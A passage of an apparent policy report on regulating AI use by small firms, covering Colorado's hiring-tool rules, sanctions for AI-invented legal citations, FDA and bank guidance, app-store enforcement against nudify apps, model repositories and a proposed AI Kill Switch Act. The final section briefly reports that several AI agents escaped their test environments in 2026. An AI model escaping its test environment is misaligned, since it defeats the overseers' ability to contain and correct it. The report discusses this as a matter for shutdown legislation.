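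The first condition refers to configuration or intention "by a person", which most naturally includes the user. If a court read "a person" to mean only the supplier, an agency that ranked applicants with a hosted chatbot, in breach of the chatbot's terms, could claim the exclusion, while an agency that ranked them with a permissively licensed model on its own workstation could not. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted to reward the agency that broke its supplier's terms.

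Losing the exclusion should not worry publishers of permissively licensed models much, because even without it they owe no documents for a use they never promoted.

### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. His office filed the first draft on 11 August and took comments until a hearing on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Business groups at the hearing complained about the short time to prepare, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while the privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, reports that Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November.

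Much of the argument was about when a score materially influences a decision. Under the adopted rule, as Staney describes it, the state presumes influence if the tool gives a person a rank, score or recommendation and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter considered other information, had enough time to do so and was free to overrule the score.

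In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the October version of this presumption, which applied when the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that it confused correlation with causation and would apply even to a trained recruiter who had reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically fair, since agreement doesn't prove influence, but the recruiter can produce notes, while the state can't know what the recruiter would have decided without the score.

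New York City lets employers judge how much the software counted, but Colorado's presumption requires them to prove it. The presumption matters for applicants whose CVs a recruiter opened, because the model's influence is obvious when a CV was rejected unread.

### Enforcement by one office

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A breach is a deceptive trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the cost estimate *SB 26-189* (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2026). If each rejected applicant who received no explanation counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for a single batch would be $39 million (1,950 × $20,000). No court would impose that on a firm with a turnover of $3 million, but the size of the penalty clearly isn't what limits deterrence.

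The 60-day cure period weakens deterrence much more. Until 2030, the attorney general must notify a firm of any breach he considers curable and give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. An agency that has never heard of the law can therefore do nothing until the letter arrives, then send the missing explanations and offer reviews. The attorney general can skip this step if he can show that the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw also reports that the attorney general's department said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt.

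The legislature appropriated $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for writing the rules in 2026–27. The estimate includes nothing for 2027–28. The department has to handle complaints with its existing staff, alongside its other deceptive-trade cases. The estimate is based on the assumption that firms would obey the law and few new court cases would follow.

Complaints are most likely to come from applicants who received a notice, asked for a review and got no proper answer. An agency that never sends notices leaves its applicants as uninformed as those in New York City, where the hiring law produced two complaints in two years. Unless an employee reports it, a firm that ignores the law completely is therefore harder to catch than one that partly complies.

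Firms must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after each decision, so the agency's private workstation offers little protection once the attorney general asks.

A court order may delay enforcement. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law. On 27 April the federal district court ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law, or any law amending it, until he had finished the rules and the court had ruled in the case. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended on 8 October. The rules have been adopted, so enforcement now depends on the court's ruling. If no ruling comes before 1 January, firms will have duties that nobody can enforce. They will still have to keep records, which could let the attorney general later examine decisions made during that period.

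### What the yearly reports will show

From January 2028 the attorney general must report to the legislature each year on enforcement. The reports will separate developers from deployers and give the number of:

- lawsuits filed and lawsuits completed;
- cure periods offered, and those in which the firm failed to fix the breach;
- violations for which no cure was possible.

The number of cure periods will be the most useful figure, because it will show how many firms received a letter, including those that never went to court. But the law does not require the reports to include firm size, the number of complaints, or how often a human review changed a decision. The reports also do not have to separate self-built tools from purchased ones. A report with no cases could mean that firms comply, that nobody has found the breaches, or that the court order is still in force.

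The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, and the whole subsection expires on 1 January 2030. Unless legislators renew it, there will be only two reports, the last in January 2029.

### How fault is divided in discrimination suits

SB 26-189 gives applicants no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under existing discrimination law. If a tool materially influenced the decision, the court must determine the developer's and the deployer's shares of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for.

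Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 from an agency that bought its ranking tool, and the court finds the vendor 40% at fault. The agency owes $60,000. If the agency instead built the tool from a general model whose publisher never intended it for hiring, the agency owes the full $100,000.

The law also voids contract clauses that make one side pay for the other's discrimination, except when the developer's product was not meant for such decisions. A publisher could therefore enforce a licence term that makes the agency cover the publisher's losses from a hiring claim. By building its own tool, the agency avoids the developer's paperwork but loses the only other party that could share the damages.

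## Oversight duties on lawyers, clinicians and banks

Lawyers, clinicians and banks were accountable for their work long before they used AI, so many of the rules for them do not need to define an AI system. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, had to settle when software "materially influences" a decision. A judge who receives a brief full of invented cases mainly needs to know who signed it. The signer has the same responsibility whether the text came from a hosted chatbot, a model on the office workstation or a trainee, so where the model runs matters less than it does under the laws on hiring tools. Whether anyone outside the firm looks at the result matters more, and that differs greatly between a court, a consulting room and a bank.

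### The duty to verify in Opinion 512

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI tools. The ABA cannot discipline lawyers, but the states, which license them, base their binding rules on the model rules.

A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves, it may not be necessary to read the rest. The EU AI Act seems to let the recruitment agency check a sample in a similar way. Lawyers have much less freedom to do this with court filings, because they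 must also not make false statements to a court and must correct any they have made.

Partners must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. If a paralegal in a 20-person law firm downloads a model and drafts with it, the lack of a vendor does not excuse the partners.

The opinion deals with hosting mainly as a confidentiality issue. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from what its users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A self-hosted model keeps the information away from outside companies, but the ABA warns that a tool that learns from its users can reveal one client's information to colleagues working for another client. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its old case files creates this risk, so it may still need consent.

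### Who answers for a court filing

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A judge can sanction a lawyer who made no such inquiry, and normally the firm as well. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas found that several lawyers for a patent owner had broken the rule by signing filings with fabricated legal authority.

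The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the generated text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court dropped the proposal. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) defended that choice while fining a lawyer $2,500 for an AI-drafted brief. Florida, by contrast, has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

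The *Fletcher* case gives some reason to doubt that certificates help. In June 2025, after another federal court found that the lawyer had acted recklessly, she swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later she filed the brief that led to the fine. A declaration is easy to sign, and a lawyer who doesn't check citations may not check declarations either. It could still help by warning lawyers who don't know that AI tools invent cases.

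### How many invented citations courts have found

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list compiled by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The list covers dozens of countries, but American cases dominate it, partly because US court records are easier to search.

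The figure counts rulings, some of which contain only a warning, and leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Many of the people in it are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries and lawyers for 587.

The number of cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though the total may rise as Charlotin finds more rulings. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem given how many cases courts handle.

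If fewer false citations are reaching courts because models have improved, the decline is no evidence that lawyers check more carefully. A lawyer who files a brief unread breaks the duty to verify even if every citation is correct, but the court then has no error to alert it. Courts can punish a failure to review only when it lets an error through, and better models make that rarer. The errors may also be getting harder to detect. Elrod observes that they are now often false quotations from real cases, which a reader can't catch just by checking that the case exists.

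### What sanctions cost

Sanctions on lawyers vary widely. At the low end, one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill calculates a median of $3,000 among US lawyer cases with a dollar figure, and a maximum of $110,204, in an Oregon case. These figures include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees. In Canada, the tribunal that disciplines Ontario's lawyers ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

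Courts also bar some lawyers from appearing before them. A Massachusetts federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries, about a fifth, recorded a professional sanction.

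If a brief cites 30 authorities and checking each takes five minutes, the check costs $750 at $300 an hour. If the only sanction were the median $3,000, skipping the check would save money on average unless the chance of being caught exceeded 25%. The chance is probably higher than that for an invented case in a contested brief, and a suspension can cost far more than $3,000. A lawyer who skips the check in a private letter of advice runs almost no risk of being caught, although Opinion 512 requires verification there too.

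### Who files them

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 US cases in Charlotin's database, which covered court orders from June 2023 to early October 2025. She included only cases involving lawyers or paralegals. Some cases involved several firms, so the sample contains 129 firms and government offices. Solo practitioners made up 50.4% and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

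These shares do not show that small firms are more likely to file invented citations, because small practices dominate the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare her sample with the number of filings by firms of each size. Large firms may also have staff who catch errors before filing. Still, the sample shows that courts regularly find breaches by firms that an AI regulator would probably never inspect. Half the firms in it consisted of one lawyer, whereas the recruitment agency has 20 employees.

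Courts also caught lawyers' misuse of AI without knowing much about the software. Only 34 of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample identified the tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. All the named tools were commercial products, so the sample contains no confirmed use of a self-hosted model. In Vaquill's larger count, 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries (79%) listed the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". Some of those lawyers could have used a model on their own computer, and the courts did not need a hosting company's logs to deal with them.

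### Why these errors come to light

Court filings go directly to opposing lawyers, who are paid to find fault with them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made AI-invented citations a well-known problem, the airline's lawyers and the court questioned at least six decisions that did not exist. The lawyers who had cited them then submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

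Courts sometimes order lawyers who file false AI citations to compensate the opposing lawyers who discovered them. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Judges also check whether lawyers have verified their citations. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements of law or fact, then asked the lawyer how she had verified them. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges found none of the quotations in the case summaries on the free websites she named and concluded, without needing to see her computer, that she had checked nothing. A quotation that does not appear in the cited case is strong evidence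 that nobody compared the two, but a ranking of 2,000 applicants contains no comparable evidence of whether a recruiter read the CVs.

Checking citations takes time that some courts do not have. A judge in Laredo, Texas, which has one of the busiest dockets in the country, complained of "scant resources" for finding false citations (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Courts also cannot always rely on opposing lawyers to catch false citations. In one 2026 case, both sides were using AI, and the judge removed the lawyers (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

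References in scientific papers are as easy to check as citations in court filings, but a reviewer who reads a paper for its ideas has little reason to look up every one, while an opposing lawyer may win the case by doing so. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Charlotin's figure counts rulings rather than citations, so the two are not directly comparable.

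Self-represented litigants have no licence to lose, yet courts catch them using invented citations by the same means as they catch lawyers, and in larger numbers. Licensing therefore does little to expose invented citations, but it lets a judge refer the lawyer afterwards to the body that can suspend them. A Florida appeals court referred a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

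### Clinicians and the FDA's test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Federal law exempts certain software that supports a clinician's decisions, and the FDA explained the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace;
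- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is closest to an oversight rule. It requires software to be designed so that review is possible, but it places no duty on the clinician. The FDA recommends, for example, that developers describe the software's logic, the data behind it and its known limitations in plain language. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because the clinician has no time for a review. In the 2026 version, the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically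 appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A human's role can take a tool outside the FDA's rules, as it can under New York City's hiring law. The FDA looks at what the tool shows its user, which an inspector can examine, while New York relies on how much weight the employer gives a score. Neither test establishes whether anyone carried out a review.

Two doctors who share a practice might download an open-weight model and have it suggest diagnoses from their notes. If the model presents the relevant facts and the guideline it relied on, the doctors can check both, and the tool may well qualify for the exemption. If it gives only a diagnosis and a confidence score, it probably doesn't qualify. Even then, the FDA would be unlikely to hear of it, because its regulations exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice from registering, and therefore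 from the usual notification before a device goes on the market. A vendor that sold the same software to other practices would not have this practitioner exemption.

Doctors remain responsible for their patients under their state licences and malpractice law, wherever the model runs. As under the GDPR, self-hosting removes a contract from the paper trail, because there is no hosting company with which US health privacy law would require an agreement on patient data.

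### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in effect since August 2025, puts a review duty directly on licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks and for supplementary support, such as preparing notes, as long as they keep full responsibility for the output. Clients must consent in writing before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the licensed professional reviews and approves it.

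The law applies to both hosted products and models running on a therapist's laptop. It also prohibits companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. The state's licensing department can investigate suspected violations and impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

The consent form is the client's best clue that software is involved. A therapist who records sessions without asking has broken the law, but the client may never learn of the recording. Even a client who signed the form can't tell whether the therapist read the treatment plan before approving it, because the plan will usually sound sensible and the client has no other plan to compare it with.

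Whether an outsider would notice unreviewed AI output therefore depends on where the output goes. The table shows this for a small practice that runs its own model.

| Output | Who outside the practice examines it | What they could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | A pharmacist | A wrong dose or a dangerous combination, but rarely a wrong diagnosis |
| Referral letter | A specialist, who also examines the patient | A diagnosis that does not fit |
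| Insurance claim | The insurer | A treatment that does not match the stated diagnosis |
| Therapy treatment plan | Usually only the client | Little, unless the plan contains an obvious factual mistake |
| Decision not to refer or treat | Nobody | Nothing, until the patient gets worse or sees another clinician |

The pharmacist is the closest equivalent to opposing counsel, because pharmacists have their own professional duties and no stake in the doctor being right. The patient in the last row resembles a rejected job applicant, because both are harmed by something that didn't happen.

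### What model risk guidance asked of banks

Bank examiners look at a firm's work without waiting for a dispute or a complaint, unlike courts and most professional regulators. From 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out their expectations in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, document them, validate them and review each one at least once a year. The guidance was not a regulation, but examiners could raise shortcomings with a bank's management.

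Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have similar competence and authority but does not explicitly require them to be independent of whoever built the system. The employee who fine-tuned the recruitment agency's model could hardly provide effective challenge to it.

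The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The three agencies issued it jointly. It keeps effective challenge, validation and the inventory as sound practice, but is narrower than SR 11-7. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but examiners can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

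The guidance covers a large bank's use of a traditional statistical model to score loan applicants. Because of the exclusion, it apparently doesn't cover a language model that the bank fine-tunes to write a score for each applicant, as the agency does with CVs, even though that model is harder to validate. Regulators leave such tools to the bank's own risk management. The OCC bulletin that accompanied the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a request for information on banks' use of AI.

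### What examiners can see

By June, bank examiners had begun asking about generative AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. OCC (2026) has published a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It includes human-in-the-loop controls, documentation that an auditor can follow, and independent challenge. The umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, has issued its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for smaller banks, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount,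 Sources Say*.

An examiner who finds a lender approving every recommendation unread may have less power to force a change than a few years ago. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Bank examiners still have far better access than any authority overseeing the recruitment agency. Federal law generally requires a full examination of each insured bank every 12 to 18 months. Examiners can read the bank's policies and validation reports, interview staff and pull individual loan files, including those of refused applicants. They can check how often loan officers overruled the model and compare refusals across groups. They can do all this even when the model runs on the bank's own servers.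 If the bank uses a hosted service instead, US law also lets regulators examine companies that provide certain services to banks.

In many US states, a firm that lends its own money to small businesses and takes no deposits needs no licence. Federal law still prohibits it from discriminating against applicants, but no examiner reviews its loan files every year or so, as happens at a bank. If the firm ranks applicants with a self-hosted model and an employee approves the results without reading them, it leaves the same evidence a bank would. An authority would see that evidence only after a complaint or a lawsuit, and a refused borrower usually knows only that the application was rejected.

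### What licensing could do for the agency

The agency's recruiters generally have no professional licence, so no body could suspend them for approving a ranking without reading it. The agency itself may need a licence, as many employment agencies do in New York City. Losing it would close the business, which few fines would do. A licensing authority also has a list of the agencies it could inspect. But if it only waits for complaints, it will rarely hear of the breaches it could punish, much like the Illinois department with therapists.

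The agency's clients are the only outsiders who see the model's recommendations, and they see only the shortlist. A client will complain if the model shortlists a forklift driver without a forklift licence, but never learns that a well-qualified driver applied and was ranked 1,400th out of 2,000. The client's check therefore protects the client but not the applicants, whom an oversight rule is meant to protect. Banks have the same problem, because a bad loan eventually shows up as a loss, but a creditworthy customer whom the bank refused does not appear in its results. Examiners' power to open the refused files matters for this reason.

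A licensing authority could borrow this method without inspecting the model at all. Suppose that 5% of the 1,950 people the agency rejected were clearly suitable, and an inspector reads 50 of the rejected CVs, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of those suitable applicants is:

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Reading 50 CVs at two minutes each takes 100 minutes. One surprising rejection would not prove that nobody reviewed the batch, since recruiters also make mistakes. But the inspector could ask the recruiter to explain it, much as the Fifth Circuit asked the lawyer to account for her quotations. A recruiter who had considered the applicant would probably have a note, or at least a reason beyond the model's score.

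The method works only if the agency has kept the rejected CVs and the scores, so the licence would have to require agencies to keep these records. The method is also better at catching individual mistakes than a small bias against one group. Only a comparison of the whole batch, like New York City's audits, could reveal that kind of bias.

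## App stores and model repositories

An app store or model repository deals with a firm when the firm obtains its software, earlier than a licensing authority, which deals with firms already in business. A few companies run the main stores and repositories, so a regulator could supervise them far more easily than thousands of small employers.

App stores and model repositories have quite different powers. Apple's App Store and Google Play sell and deliver finished apps. A model repository is a website where developers publish weights for others to download. The best known is run by Hugging Face, an American company.

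| | App store | Model repository |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Developers who register and accept the store's rules | Almost anyone with an account |
| Check before publication | Staff or software review each app and its updates | Software scans files for malicious code, but nobody routinely tests what the model can do |
| Conditions for the user | An account, an age rating and sometimes a payment | Usually none, unless the publisher "gates" the model, so that users must log in and accept terms |
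| Removal | The store delists the app and can close the developer's account | The site deletes or blocks the page |
| Updates | The store sends them to phones that have the app | The publisher posts a new file, and users decide whether to download it |
| Knowledge of later use | Downloads, purchases, reviews and some crash data | Download counts, plus the names of accounts that passed a gate |

Operators of app stores and model repositories do not see what people do with software after downloading it. A store keeps a connection to the phone, but a repository's involvement ends when the download finishes.

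### How well stores enforce their own bans

"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, are a good test of how well app stores enforce their rules, because Apple and Google already ban them and anyone with a photo can check whether an app breaks the ban. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, has run that check three times in 2026.

Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, with 38 in both. In January the group's testers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and also tried apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated photos of fictitious women and used only free features. An analytics firm estimated that the apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117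 million. The stores keep up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share could have reached $35 million. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. Apple later restored two, according to Bonifield of The Verge, who cites CNBC.

The April test covered the stores' search functions. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports that 18 of the 46 apps found through search in Apple's store, and 20 of the 49 on Google Play, could undress a woman in a photo. Both stores ran advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. After the group and Bloomberg News shared their findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven. Three apps from the January list were still on Google Play. Two of them now produced bikini pictures instead of nudes, so the first round of pressure had some effect on apps that stayed.

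By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The testers set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and also searched for milder terms such as "AI photo editor". Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that 135 apps were available to these accounts, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals are hard to compare with January's because the broader search terms probably brought in popular general-purpose editors, and the figures include people who used the apps only for ordinary photo editing.

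In a working paper covered by Indicator, a publication about online deception, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores. They found that 109 could make fake nudes of real people and another 16 refused only some attempts.

The stores mostly removed apps named on a list from outside the companies. Legal action also prompted Apple to remove several more apps in July, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). Apps that the stores had delisted still worked on the October test phones. Google has been able to delete malicious apps from Android phones remotely since 2010, so leaving them installed was partly a choice, at least in Google's case.

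### Apps that change after review

Some developers show reviewers a harmless app and switch on the banned feature later. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a Wired investigation of more than 400 connected apps and websites that posed as services such as language tutors and workout coaches. Once installed, each app contacted a server that controlled whether the user saw the explicit version. Arriving through an ad on a Meta platform seems to have been one trigger. Apple's reviewers would have seen the harmless version. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

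Apple responded in October by tightening its rules on hidden features and fake nudes, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that the old rules already prohibited these apps and argues that review can only catch this kind of deception after the fact.

Stricter policing has drawbacks as well. Tsai also quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, as saying that reviewers now close developers' accounts for dishonesty with no apparent oversight, in one case without naming the app or the offence. A store that had to enforce a vague duty such as "meaningful human review" would probably make more mistakes of this sort, since its staff can recognise a nude picture more reliably than a bad hiring process.

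### Age checks in Texas and Utah

The stores enforced their own rules in these cases, and might try harder if a law required it. Texas is testing this with Senate Bill 2420, which requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in it. Developers must state which of four age groups their app suits.

The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025 a federal judge in Austin, Robert Pitman, blocked it as a likely violation of the First Amendment, comparing it to making every bookstore check its customers' ages at the door. In late May the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law during the appeal because it thought the state would probably win (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Cobler and Nguyen 2026,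 *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Similar laws passed in Utah and Louisiana were not yet in force then.

So a state can, for now, place a legal duty on the stores. They are well placed to carry it out because they already have an account for each user and control downloads. But the Texas law still relies on developers to describe their apps truthfully, and a parent asked to approve "AI Photo Editor" learns little from the name. In the October test, false descriptions were a main reason a 13-year-old could get nudify apps.

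A comparable law for repositories might require Hugging Face to ask each user what they plan to use a model for. It would probably face Pitman's objection too, and the users' answers would be as reliable as the developers' age ratings.

### What happens to a model after its removal

Repositories have less control over a file once it is public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the model, and its licence allowed them to republish it, so the copies stayed on Hugging Face. When pressure from card processors led Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models of real people, users moved thousands of the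 banned models to Hugging Face.

Many people wanted these models. An obscure model may well disappear when its publisher deletes it, and there seems to be no good measurement of how many do. The agency's model is popular and general-purpose, so copies would certainly survive. Gates have the same weakness as removals, because volunteers post quantised copies of gated models on pages without a gate, and a 4-bit copy is what the agency is looking for.

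MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments could ban dangerous open-weight models because people would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. In MacCarthy's view, a ban would drive such models underground, and ordinary companies would not bother to look for them there. MacCarthy also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposing view that weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a ban would stop only the law-abiding.

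Peng's point favours the ban in the agency's case. A recruitment firm has no reason to search obscure sites for a prohibited model when a legal one would work, so removing the prohibited model from the main repository would probably be enough. MacCarthy's argument about cloud companies is weaker here, because the agency can run its model without one. But no government has a reason to ban this model, since it is a hiring tool only because the agency uses it as one.

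### Why licence terms bind weakly

A publisher could instead allow a model but forbid certain uses of it through an acceptable-use policy. Google's 2024 policy for its Gemma models came close to an oversight rule by prohibiting automated decisions in fields such as employment.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% carried a permissive open-source licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their licences nor their model cards (the pages describing each model) mention it.

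Even where a policy exists, Chae and colleagues give several reasons why it may not bind the person who downloads the weights:

- An open-source licence grants permission and needs no agreement from the user. A restriction on use needs one, and American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- A licence such as Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights to use the model, which leaves little room for a separate list of prohibited uses.
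- These licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, so weights may not qualify for it at all.
- The publisher usually has no means of finding out what the user does.

A gate that makes users accept the terms before downloading would solve the first problem but do nothing about the last. A publisher also has little to gain from suing a firm of 20 people that paid it nothing, and a rejected applicant is not a party to the licence.

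### Controls that depend on a host

A hosting company can filter and log use of a model and cut off access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty such mechanisms for governing models in use, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial production. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

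A top rating means that a major provider runs the technology, which may or may not be good enough for a regulator. According to Ansari, the technology is ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. All the evidence comes from four commercial vendors. The paper treats models on local machines as a limit on what its ratings cover and does not rate them separately, so the fifteen top-rated technologies cannot be counted as fifteen ways to supervise the agency.

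Ansari also distinguishes four roles from which someone might defeat a control: developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner. At a hosted service, different parties often hold these roles, and the host can check on its customers. The agency holds three of the roles itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. Controls on a platform outside the model can survive fine-tuning, but the agency has no such platform.

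### Shutdown orders and weights already in circulation

After several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, members of Congress proposed requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. The best-known bill is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

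The bill covers a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates the technology, or a system that includes it;
- it offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

The model itself must have cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The agency fails the second and third conditions, and its model probably fails the cost test.

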